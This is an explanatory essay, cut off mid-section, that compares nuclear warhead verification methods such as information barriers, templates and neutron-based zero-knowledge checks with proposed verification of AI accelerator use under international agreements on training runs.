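# Which Lessons of Nuclear Warhead Verification Carry Over to AI Chips

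## How warheads have been checked, and what a check on AI chips would do

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that an object a state presents as a warhead really is one, and that the state then takes it apart. The state that owns the warhead is the host. The party that wants the evidence, which may be another state or an international agency, is the inspector. Weapons laboratories in the United States, Russia, Britain and China have all worked on the problem, the American ones since the 1960s. It remains hard because the inspector has to judge an object whose design the host will not reveal. Researchers who study international agreements on AI face a similar problem. If states agreed to limit how they train or use powerful AI models, each would want evidence about the others' AI chips, but none would hand over its own models and data to provide it.

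### Why the host will not open the container

The obvious way for a host to cheat on a warhead limit is to present a dummy for dismantlement and keep the real weapon. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser expect this problem to grow, because future treaties may cap every warhead in an arsenal, including short-range weapons and those in storage, which inspectors cannot infer from missile silos or submarines. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British government's research programme, quotes a 2007 speech in which the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, set out the task. The inspector has to confirm that the object going in is a warhead, that the parts coming out belong to that object, and that they are not reused in new weapons.

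Inspectors could settle the first point by looking inside, but the host cannot allow it. One reason is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which the recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons. Many governments take this to mean that nobody may pass on design information learned during an inspection. Britain reads the treaty more strictly and holds that the inspection must not reveal such information even to the inspector. National security is another reason. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British programme also had to consider terrorists, so it ruled out disclosure to any inspector, whatever their nationality or credentials.

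Measuring from outside the container does not avoid this problem. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a good detector a metre or two away can record their spectrum. A physicist can use it to work out the isotopic composition of the fissile material, its geometry, and the thickness of the materials around it. Staff at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's warhead laboratory, considered showing inspectors only selected slices of the spectrum, but doubted that any useful slice would be safe to release.

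### One inspection, from the container to the light

The usual solution is an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The research programmes are similar enough that one can describe a typical inspection.

Before a warhead check, the two sides negotiate which questions the equipment may be used to answer and where the thresholds lie. The host supplies the equipment, because anything used next to explosives and plutonium has to meet the host's safety rules, but both sides examine the design, hardware and software. On the day of the check, the host brings the weapon in a closed container with a tag that is hard to copy and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the container since the inspector last saw it. The inspector checks both, and host staff position the detector and start the measurement.

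The next steps are hidden from the inspector. In a hypothetical American design from 2000, which Anderson and colleagues reproduce on their cover, the detector views the container through a tungsten iris that opens and closes, so the inspector does not know how much radiation it lets through. A simple computer, built mostly on a single board, analyses the radiation spectrum. The computer sits inside a grounded metal enclosure that blocks stray electronic emissions, and a watchdog circuit reacts if anyone opens the enclosure. A one-way optical link carries the result to a plain display, where the inspector sees a light that means pass or fail.

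If the object passes, the host takes it into a dismantlement cell, which the inspector may search before and after the work but not during it. Monitors at the entrances are used to detect fissile material going in or out by the wrong route. The containers that come out get their own tags, which the inspector can match to the tag on the container that went in. These controls are meant to stop the host from swapping the container after the check, which would undermine the result.

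The meaning of the light depends on the type of measurement. An attribute measurement tests the object against agreed properties. The Trilateral Initiative, a joint project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that ran from 1996 to 2002, settled on three of them:

- plutonium is present;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less, as in weapons-grade material;
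- the mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed minimum, which the prototype set at 2 kilograms.

Attribute systems have the advantage that an inspector can try them out on unclassified material and nobody has to store a secret between inspections. But a lump of weapons-grade plutonium heavier than 2 kilograms would pass all three tests even if it had never been part of a bomb.

A template measurement compares the object with a reference measurement, the template, taken from another object that both sides accept as genuine. The template can be simple. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a system from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States uses only 16 numbers, the gamma-ray counts in 16 energy bands. An earlier version has confirmed the identity of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, in their containers at Pantex,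 the American assembly plant, since 1994. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. Templates can also distinguish between types of warhead.

The drawback is that the template is secret and has to be kept intact between inspections in a place that neither side can reach alone. The object used to make the template also has to be real. If the host substitutes a dummy, every later copy of that dummy will match the template. A US Department of Energy study of 1996–97 suggested that the host line up several objects it declares to be of one type and let the inspector pick a few. A computer would then check that their spectra agree, without showing the spectra to anyone, and store the average under a double lock. This protects against one odd item in the batch, but not against a batch made up entirely of dummies. Yan and Glaser mention a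 better source, a random choice among warheads deployed on missiles, where a state would take a considerable risk by mounting fakes.

### Two parties and one machine

All of this assumes that both sides trust the equipment, and each needs to trust it for something different. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the standard names. Authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment reports truthfully. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that it leaks no secrets and, inside a weapons plant, that it is safe. (British papers often use "authentication" for confirming the warhead itself, which is another job.)

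The inspector worries about an override that turns the light to "pass" for whatever the host puts in front of the detector. To guard against it, Tolk recommends reading all the source code, comparing parts under X-ray and microscope with a trusted "golden copy", and buying the parts anonymously so that an adversary does not know which ones to doctor. The host worries about a concealed sensor or transmitter, and about subtler leaks. For instance, if the equipment stops counting after a short time, the inspector can infer that the source is strong.

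These two efforts conflict. One of the inspector's best tools is to pick a unit at random and take it apart in a trusted laboratory, often destroying it. Tolk notes that this is no longer possible once the unit has measured a sensitive item. The unit may then hold the secrets it is meant to protect, so the host will not release it. After certifying the equipment, the host lets only its own trusted people be alone with it, but the inspector has reason to suspect those people. If the inspector were the last to be alone with it instead, the inspector could have added a transmitter. Only one party can have the equipment last, so the other has reason to worry that it was altered.

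Ordinary testing does not resolve the deadlock, because an adversary can build in what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that makes the equipment behave correctly in every test and falsely in actual use. Seals and tamper-indicating enclosures help more. They let one party leave the machine with the other and check later whether anyone opened it, although both parties then have to trust the seal. Direct confirmation of warheads gives the highest confidence of any approach, according to slides from the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security (2020), but the same slides describe authenticating and certifying information barriers as "extremely difficult".

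### A thin record

Governments have mostly avoided the difficulty by counting the vehicles that carry warheads. The treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributed warheads to them. When inspectors did get close to a missile's payload, they counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads to their targets, under covers that the host had fitted. They did not establish what was inside the cones. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo recount in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the START treaty of 1991 had elaborate verification rules, its 2002 successor had none, and New START brought them back in 2010. New START expired in February 2026. Shorter-range warheads never came under formal verification, a gap that *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) aims to fill. The Defense Science Board's *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring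 and Verification Technologies* (2014), written for the Pentagon, judged the existing treaty tools inadequate for accounting for warheads themselves rather than the vehicles that deliver them.

Direct confirmation of warheads has taken place almost entirely in research programmes and exercises. Five main ones took place between 1967 and 2010, and there have been more exercises since.

| Date | Exercise | Object of the measurements | Participants |
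|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 1967 | Field Test 34, at four US nuclear plants | 40 real weapons and 32 fakes | American inspection teams |
| July 1989 | Black Sea experiment, aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* | One cruise missile with its warhead | American and Soviet scientists |
| August 2000 | Demonstration at Los Alamos | Plutonium, tested for six attributes | American experts, with Russian officials as audience |
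| From 2007 | UK–Norway Initiative | A mock-up bomb containing cobalt-60 and sodium-22 | A nuclear-weapon state and a state without such weapons |
| June 2009 | Demonstration at Sarov, Russia, of the Trilateral Initiative's prototype | Reference samples of several kilograms of plutonium | Russian and American specialists |

Field Test 34, held in 1967, is the oldest of these and the most informative about cheating, because the organisers cheated on purpose. With the lowest level of access, the inspectors judged fewer than half of the objects correctly, whereas calling every object genuine would have scored 56 per cent. With the highest level of access, they judged about 80 per cent correctly. In separate trials, the organisers tampered with 80 measurements of plutonium and uranium, and the inspectors caught three at most. The final report concluded that high certainty requires high access.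 The test predates information barriers, so it does not show how well a modern instrument would have done. The British programme started from the view that technology had improved enough to avoid the trade-off between access and certainty. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this aim was at odds with the findings of both the 1967 test and the 1996–97 study.

The Black Sea experiment went to the other extreme and used no information barrier. A team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, placed a germanium detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, ran it for about 20 minutes and kept the full gamma spectrum. The spectrum showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239 but apparently revealed nothing sensitive about the design, possibly because the Soviet side allowed only one reading. Some people have since suggested that the object was not a warhead,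 which is hard to disprove from the measurement because there was no agreed reference to compare it with.

The Trilateral Initiative came closest to a working system, but it ended in 2002 after nearly 200 meetings with the prototype unfinished. The demonstration at Sarov took place in 2009 under a different agreement. By then the attribute method had lost much of its purpose. American and Russian laboratories had developed much of it for the Mayak storage site, but Yan and Glaser note that Russia decided to store only plutonium in unclassified form at Mayak, so nobody used the method on warhead components there.

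A treaty inspection would need a real warhead, a foreign inspector and a working information barrier together, and none of the five exercises had all three. Pantex has used templates routinely for decades, but there the United States checks its own property and has no rival to convince. Warhead verification therefore offers AI verification well-developed designs and arguments, but little experience of using them between adversaries.

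### What a check on AI chips would have to show

In the AI case, the objects are accelerators, which are chips specialised for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors that Nvidia sells to data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example of a rule that states might want to enforce, which is that any training run with certain high-risk characteristics, such as a very large amount of computation, would need advance approval from an independent auditor. A state that followed such a rule would want to know that its rivals were not secretly training models without approval. The host here is the state or company whose chips and data centres are inspected. Its secrets are its models, data and software, and sometimes the location of its data centres.

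The inspector would need to know where the chips are, whether anyone has altered them, and what they computed. A declaration that omits a data centre is worthless however carefully the inspector examines the others, and knowing what the chips computed matters because the same chip can train a forbidden model one month and forecast the weather the next.

Nobody can read these answers off a chip by looking at it. Most proposals therefore rely on chip mechanisms, features in or beside an accelerator that record, prove or limit what it does. The main kinds are these:

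- Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its own identity, software or activity, made with a secret key that the manufacturer builds in.
- Location checks have the chip answer a signal from servers at known places, and the delay of the reply sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.
- Activity logs store cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix data such as a model's current state, so that the host cannot later change its account of what it trained.
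- Usage limits make the chip slow down or stop without a fresh licence, or prevent it from joining too large a cluster.
- Network taps sit on the cables between chips and copy or hash the traffic, which gives the inspector something to compare with the host's account.
- Tamper-evident packaging and sensors show whether someone has opened the chip or the server around it.

Like the information barrier, a chip mechanism handles secret data and is supposed to release only what the parties agreed. It also raises the same conflict between authentication and certification. The inspector has to trust a device that may spend years in the host's building, and the host has to accept that the device is not spying on its models. Baker expects that inspectors would have to visit data centres to verify that the mechanisms are present and intact, which amounts to authentication.

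Baker is fairly optimistic, concluding that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems to a scale that nuclear arms control has already managed. The evidence comes from IAEA safeguards, the treaties on delivery vehicles and the bans on nuclear tests. It is good evidence that states will accept inspectors on sensitive sites and pay for them. But none of those systems used an information barrier to confirm a secret object. The first preparation on Baker's list is to develop secure, privacy-preserving methods of inspecting hardware, which is the part that warhead researchers have found hardest.

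Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. The number in use is somewhat lower, because the underlying database, *AI Chip Sales*, includes delivered chips that may not be running yet and chips that owners have retired. Most of the database's individual estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two.

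Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* allows for a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, and estimates that about four-fifths of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was in service. The share of chips in service was probably a little higher, because the newest chips, which were still waiting to run, are the most powerful. This suggests that between 16 and 20 million accelerators were in use at the start of 2026, before subtracting any that had been retired.

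The total has risen since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports shipments of roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's own accelerators, in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Even at the height of the Cold War, the nuclear powers held only tens of thousands of warheads, few enough that an inspector could plan to measure them one at a time.

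## Stating the claim: a physical object against a history of computation

A template check on a warhead describes one object at the time of measurement. Tags and seals extend the result past that time, because a warhead that nobody has opened or swapped is still the same object a year later.

An agreement on AI chips would need a different kind of claim. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and neither may carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. To show compliance, each state has to establish that none of its covered chips took part in an undeclared large run over a period of months. This is a negative claim about the past activity of many machines. Seals cannot extend the claim beyond an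 inspection, because an intact chip can start a forbidden run as soon as the inspector leaves.

Computation is usually measured in arithmetic operations. An American executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) quotes a peak of 312 trillion operations a second for the A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, in a common training format. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 37,000 of these chips for 100 days. No single chip can break such a rule, so the inspector has to know which chips worked together.

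States might also want rules that have little to do with quantity. One of Baker's examples would make developers stop training a large model once it reached a certain score on an agreed hacking benchmark. Another would require models in autonomous weapons to undergo certain kinds of training that make them less likely to misbehave. An inspector could count every operation in a data centre and still not know whether its owner had followed either rule. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) likewise treats raw evidence of chip use as only an input to two later checks, on whether the host described the work correctly and whether the work was allowed.

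The AI claim is easier to state in one respect, because a limit on operations reveals nothing about anyone's model. For an attribute check, the parties must choose properties that characterize warheads, and Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) point out in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that this choice may itself reveal design information.

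### How a neutron beam can compare two secret objects

A warhead's secrets are its geometry and isotopic make-up, which are fixed properties of an object that the host can lock away. Physicists have used this to design physical masks that ensure the instrument never records the secrets, whereas an ordinary information barrier records the secret spectrum and relies on a computer to withhold it.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a working example. They adapted an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Their detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles accumulate over several exposures, so a tube keeps a running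 total without any electronics. An inspection would go like this:

1. The parties agree on a number N, the count that a tube should show after a full exposure with nothing in the beam.
2. The host, working alone, finds out how many bubbles R form at each position behind a genuine item. It then exposes the tube for that position until it contains N − R bubbles. The result is like a photographic negative of the item. The host prepares one such set of tubes for each item, including the reference item that the inspector already trusts.
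3. The inspector names an angle and a beam energy, and decides at random which set of tubes goes behind which item.
4. The beam passes through each item. A genuine item adds R bubbles to the N − R already in the tube, which makes N.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If every tube shows N, apart from random scatter, the item passes.

The inspector learns nothing from a row of identical counts, because she could have predicted them before the inspection. She also learns nothing from the random scatter in the radiation counts, because it depends only on the expected total, which is the same as with no object in the beam.

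The random choice in step 3 is meant to catch a host that prepares false negatives to suit its dummies. The host's best plan is to make every item except the reference a dummy and supply matching tubes. It then escapes if the inspector puts the one honest set behind the reference item, which has a probability of 1/n for n items. Otherwise, it escapes only if a mismatched pair passes by luck. If the probability of that is at most β, the host's overall chance of escaping is at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), or 19 per cent with ten items and a β of 0.1. Repeating the test lowers this chance.

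Philippe and colleagues tried the method on stacks of steel and aluminium cubes, with seven tubes and an N of about 1,200. The matching stack produced a flat row, and three altered stacks were clearly different. In a fourth, an aluminium cube had replaced a steel one, and chance alone would produce a deviation as large as the one measured about 1.3 per cent of the time. Treaty parties would need to agree beforehand whether to call such a result a failure or to test again. The secrecy also depends on the host's honesty, since a mismatched item leaves part of its image in the tubes. The designers regard this as a useful deterrent to cheating.

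Fast neutrons interact in much the same way with different isotopes, so a dummy made from the wrong grade of plutonium might pass. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, addressed this weakness by using slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. Their mask is a filter of secret composition that the host places in the beam. The inspector sees only the combined absorption of filter and object, and compares it with the result for a trusted object behind the same filter. The host uses a new filter for each viewing angle, because several views through one filter might reveal the object's shape. In simulations with a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector could not tell whether the mass of the pit was close to zero or well above what a bomb needs.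 The experiment used molybdenum and tungsten. Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that the method is fully zero-knowledge.

They also calculated that plutonium ageing should not cause false alarms when the pits being compared were made less than ten years apart. A comparison with a trusted pit can therefore stay valid for years, whereas a model in training changes with every update.

### Why the mask does not fit a model

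The secrets in the AI case are the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the code that trained it and the data it learned from. Because these are all digital, verification would be easier than it is with warheads if an inspector only needed to know whether two files were the same. The host could publish a cryptographic commitment to a file, and the inspector could later check that the host was using exactly that file, without a neutron source or random measurement error.

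An inspector usually needs to know how a model file was produced, not whether it matches another file. An honest developer's next model is supposed to differ from its last one, so there is no reference model to compare it with. A file from a forbidden training run can also have the same size and format as one from a permitted run.

The neutron methods also rely on quantities that add. Absorption in the filter adds to absorption in the warhead, and bubbles add to bubbles, so the host can cancel or blur its secret with a suitable piece of material. Weights and code have no mass or thickness that would show compliance. Chips do produce heat, draw power and emit electromagnetic noise, but these effects are only loosely related to the work. Kimpson and colleagues studied how far a trusted power meter could limit hidden computation. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the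 data and the voltage, all of which the host controls. The same power trace can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little. They conclude that power readings alone are a weak constraint, and that the constraint tightens if the inspector gets more access, such as permission to rerun the declared work.

The same physical signals can reveal much of the secret. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered a model's architecture from the magnetic emissions of a graphics processor or from traffic on its memory bus. Nobody in those experiments was trying to evade the sensor. A determined host could probably hide more, and could also use the same methods to mislead the inspector. Simple physical measurements of a chip thus tend to expose the secret fairly well but establish the claim poorly, whereas the bubble tubes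 establish the claim well and expose little of the secret.

Model weights can be copied, which makes verification harder for both the host and the inspector than it is with warheads. Someone who obtains a file of weights has the model and needs only chips to run it, while someone who obtains a radiograph of a warhead still needs plutonium and a factory. The host may never notice the theft, because the original file stays where it was. The host can also continue training a copy at another site, which makes the inspector's job harder. A warhead can be in only one place, so confirming it at least establishes where it is.

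The host has more freedom in the AI case. The NPT restricts what a nuclear-weapon state may reveal about its warheads, but no comparable treaty forbids a company from showing its model to an inspector, and some developers publish their weights. A host can also use mathematical methods to mask a computation, which is where the idea of zero-knowledge proofs came from. These methods depend on cryptography and computing power, so the warhead experiments provide little evidence of how well they would work.

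### Access that reassures also exposes

The two parties may fail to agree even on a technically sound check, because it would also reveal other information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, and enough inspectors could always catch a cheat, so without this problem most rivals should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off.

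Their explanation is a model in which one state may secretly arm and another watches, detecting cheating with probability τ. If τ is below some level L, the watched state gains by cheating, and the watcher has no reason to trust the deal. Spies and satellites may be enough to raise τ to L. If they are not, the watched state has to grant access, which also reveals other things, such as weak points in its defences. If τ is above some level U, the watcher gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal that depends on access is therefore possible only if L is no higher than U. If inspections revealed only whether the watched state was complying, there would be no upper limit, and the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

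Coe and Vaynman support the model with cases from three periods. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The office that hid those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have required, partly because they would have shown how low its stores were. In the 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower access. At a Soviet missile plant, the United States planned to use a sensor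 that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other types.

The records that Coe and Vaynman quote are good evidence that governments resisted inspection for this reason, but weaker evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The claim that fuller inspections would have averted the 2003 Iraq war is close to guesswork.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what other secrets are "colocated", in Coe and Vaynman's term, with the thing under inspection. A large AI cluster is a bad case because, as Daley notes, it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who studied its network traffic and level of use might learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. The stakes may also be higher than in Coe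 and Vaynman's cases. Their inspectors might have learned how to attack a rival's forces more effectively, whereas an inspector who stole a model's weights would have acquired the capability itself.

### Where AI clusters fall on two scales

This trade-off varies between technologies, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes much of the variation to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state can convert it from one use to the other. An agreement needs more inspection when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and each inspection puts more secrets at risk when integration is high.

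| | Niche technology | Integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Inspection is risky, but a little is enough (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Much inspection is necessary, but it exposes little else (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no successful agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970) |

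A uranium enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need extensive access to tell what it is for. States have granted that access because the nuclear industry is largely separate from everything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention any risk outside the nuclear programme. Baker's optimism about AI draws on this record, but an AI data centre may hold secrets from many industries and the armed forces, which is a reason to discount some of that optimism.

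Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face insurmountable difficulties. That conclusion goes beyond their data, because they examined 24 weapon technologies and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. Their argument is also about distinguishing military AI from civilian AI, which a limit on training computation does not require. Under such a limit, the inspector has to distinguish a large training run from other heavy use of the same chips, whoever the customer is.

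The cluster and its activity fall in different places on the two scales. A site with tens of thousands of accelerators is a large industrial plant that needs a great deal of power and cooling, so it is fairly easy to recognise. It is also highly integrated, which puts it near the warships. The accelerators' activity belongs in the dead zone, because the operator can use the same racks to train a model or to answer customers' questions, and can switch between these uses by loading different software.

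These positions can change. In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, in large part because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. States could try to create a similar separation for AI by confining large training runs to dedicated sites. Coe and Vaynman describe a more drastic version for the interwar years, a ban on making any motorised vehicles, which would have made limits on armies easier to check but severely disrupted civilian life. Dedicated training sites would be far less disruptive, but companies could no longer freely move chips between training and serving customers.

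Vaynman and Volpe suggest another solution, which is to regulate how states use a technology without restricting who has it. They acknowledge that this allows a response only after the damage is done. That would be little use to a state that wanted advance warning of a rival's training runs.

### Harmless data and better analysts

Vaynman (2021) cautioned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that improved monitoring does not always make arms control easier. Daley applies the point to AI, which would be both the subject of the agreement and a tool for analysing what the inspectors collect. A series of summary reports from a data centre might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could combine either with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. The host's rival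 can also store the data and study it years later with much better systems.

Daley expects a feedback loop. A host that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves the inspector less certain about compliance. The inspector then asks for more access, and the host becomes even more reluctant because it assumes the worst about what a modern analyst could do with that access. A better monitoring tool could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Domestic opponents can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.

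Daley argues from incentives and does not measure how strong the loop would be. One historical case also points the other way. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible in 1972, after similar talks failed in 1964. Satellites improved detection without requiring the host to hand anything over, so the loop should be strongest where the inspector depends on data from the host. AI verification would require a lot of such data, because a satellite can help find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

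Daley's proposed remedy is a requirement called filterability. The monitoring channel must separate the compliance claim from everything else, and the host must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen is not enough. A technical body would test each channel for leaks, including those that appear only after many queries or in combination with other data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but considers it conjecture that anything similar would hold against a hostile state. The requirement also could not restrain intelligence agencies that draw on other sources.

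### Which claims can be separated from the secret

Filterability is easiest for the claim that a particular chip is present at a declared site. An attestation of the chip's identity need not include the model it is running, and an inspector can check a seal without seeing any data. These checks do reveal where the chips are and how many the host has, which a government may well consider sensitive. But states have accepted this kind of disclosure before. Baker points out that nearly all states have declared their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

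Evidence for the claim that a host has no other chips is found outside the declared data centre, in sales records, satellite images and intelligence. No channel inside the data centre can therefore support that claim, however well the channel filters.

When the claim is about the amount of computation, what the inspector learns depends largely on how detailed the reports are. If the equipment released only the words "within the limit" each week, an honest host would produce the same message every time, and the inspector would learn no more from it than from a flat row of bubbles. Hourly figures for chip use would reveal the pattern of the host's research. So would gaps in the reports, if chips stopped reporting whenever they broke down or moved to another project. Longer reporting periods hide more of this but delay the warning. With quarterly reports, a host could complete a six-week run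 and copy the model before the inspector saw anything wrong. In Daley's example, some disclosure is intentional. The host has to announce each large run beforehand because the purpose of the agreement is to give the other side early knowledge of it.

Verifying even this modest claim requires more than a total of each chip's computation, because a host could split a forbidden run across many chips or several sites and keep each below a suspicious level. To add up the run's computation, the monitoring equipment has to identify which chips exchanged data, and the pattern of those exchanges may reveal how the laboratory organises its training.

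Separation becomes harder when the inspector wants to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Evidence that would distinguish training from serving customers includes network traffic, memory traffic and changes in chip use over time. Some of this evidence can also reveal a model's architecture. The parties could use a device to analyze this evidence and release only a label such as "training", but that device would be an information barrier, and they would have the same difficulties trusting it.

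Rules about a model's abilities or training methods are the hardest to check in this way, because the fact the inspector wants to establish is part of the secret. An exact score for hacking ability would show a rival how dangerous the host's model is, even if the test leaked nothing else. The parties could agree to reveal only whether the score was above the limit, but a rival's intelligence service would value that answer too. The testing equipment would have to run the model to produce that answer, and both sides would have to trust the equipment.

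## Getting both sides to trust the measuring equipment

An information barrier is useful only if both sides trust it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that the barrier moves the verification problem from the warhead to software and electronics, which then need their own checks for spyware, back doors and other hidden functions. The software and electronics in a mechanism for verifying AI chips need the same checks.

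Warhead researchers have mostly tried to make the equipment so simple that each side can examine all of it. A technician can measure a resistor in a few seconds, and there is little else to know about it. A modern computer has many more places to hide something, because its behaviour depends on its circuits, stored programs and every input since it started up.

### Purpose-built barriers

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started work on one of the first information barriers in the late 1980s, and at least six more prototypes had followed by 2015. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed these prototypes and found that most of the projects had discussed simplicity as a way to build confidence but few had achieved it.

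An American system that tested for six attributes used four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. Its successor ran Windows XP. Sandia's template system was more compact, but *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) notes that it used a commercial board with a processor of about 4 million transistors. The system also contained a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit depends on a configuration file that engineers load after manufacture. An inspector who has confirmed that such a chip is genuine still has to check the file.

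The host supplies such equipment both for safety and to protect its secrets. In the manual for Sandia's system, protecting classified information takes priority over the inspector's confidence, so the inspector starts with a machine supplied by the host.

The UK–Norway Initiative used a much smaller processor and published its circuit diagrams and software. In 2015, Kütt and Glaser's group tried a cheap commercial board with open software but a proprietary processor and circuit. Publishing a design lets anyone check it for mistakes, but does not prove that the device being used matches it.

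Kütt and Glaser consider an information barrier successful if the host allows it near classified items and the inspector, who might need access to the device afterwards, has high confidence in the result. They concluded that no system had met both conditions in thirty years of research.

### An Apple II as an inspection instrument

Their own solution used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered many early home computers. The chip has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

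Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such a chip. First, it has so little capacity that hiding a program in it would be extremely difficult. Second, it is so old that a saboteur would have had to plant a flaw in the 1970s that stayed hidden for more than forty years and happened to defeat a device nobody had yet designed.

The prototype is an Apple IIe with two home-made circuit cards and a standard gamma-ray detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them into 12 broad energy bands. It then adds up (M − T)²/T over all 12 bands, where M is the measured count in a band and T is the template's count. The object fails if the total is above an agreed threshold. In the trial, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine item, and the fake was the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby. The totals from 150 measurements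 of each were clearly separate. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, so a person could read all of it.

These sources are only stand-ins for a warhead, and the transistor count covers only the processor. Both sides would also have to examine the Apple's memory and the converter that digitizes the detector's signal, which are separate chips. Trusting a 6502 because it is old also requires proof of its age, since factories still make the chip and a forger could pass off a new, altered one as old. Kütt and Glaser suggested checking chips against the known circuit with X-ray microscopes, or confirming their age directly, but left both for later work.

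Old processors are fast enough for warhead inspections because radiation detectors produce little data. The Apple can handle at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second, and an inspection would need only a tenth of that. But a single cable in an AI cluster can carry hundreds of billions of bits a second, which no chip from the 1970s could record.

The argument from age carries over a little better. Manufacturers built millions of accelerators before any treaty specified a check, so nobody could have designed them to defeat that particular check. But intelligence services already had other reasons to want backdoors in those chips, and new software can change what a chip does long after it is made.

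### Five hundred parts and no software

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, removed the computer from the measuring equipment. They built on Engel and Danagoulian's method, which compares how objects absorb slow neutrons behind a secret mask. A generator releases the neutrons in short pulses, and a detector stands two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive earlier, so the arrival time gives each neutron's energy. Previous versions of the method sent the signal to a digitizer, which recorded the whole spectrum.

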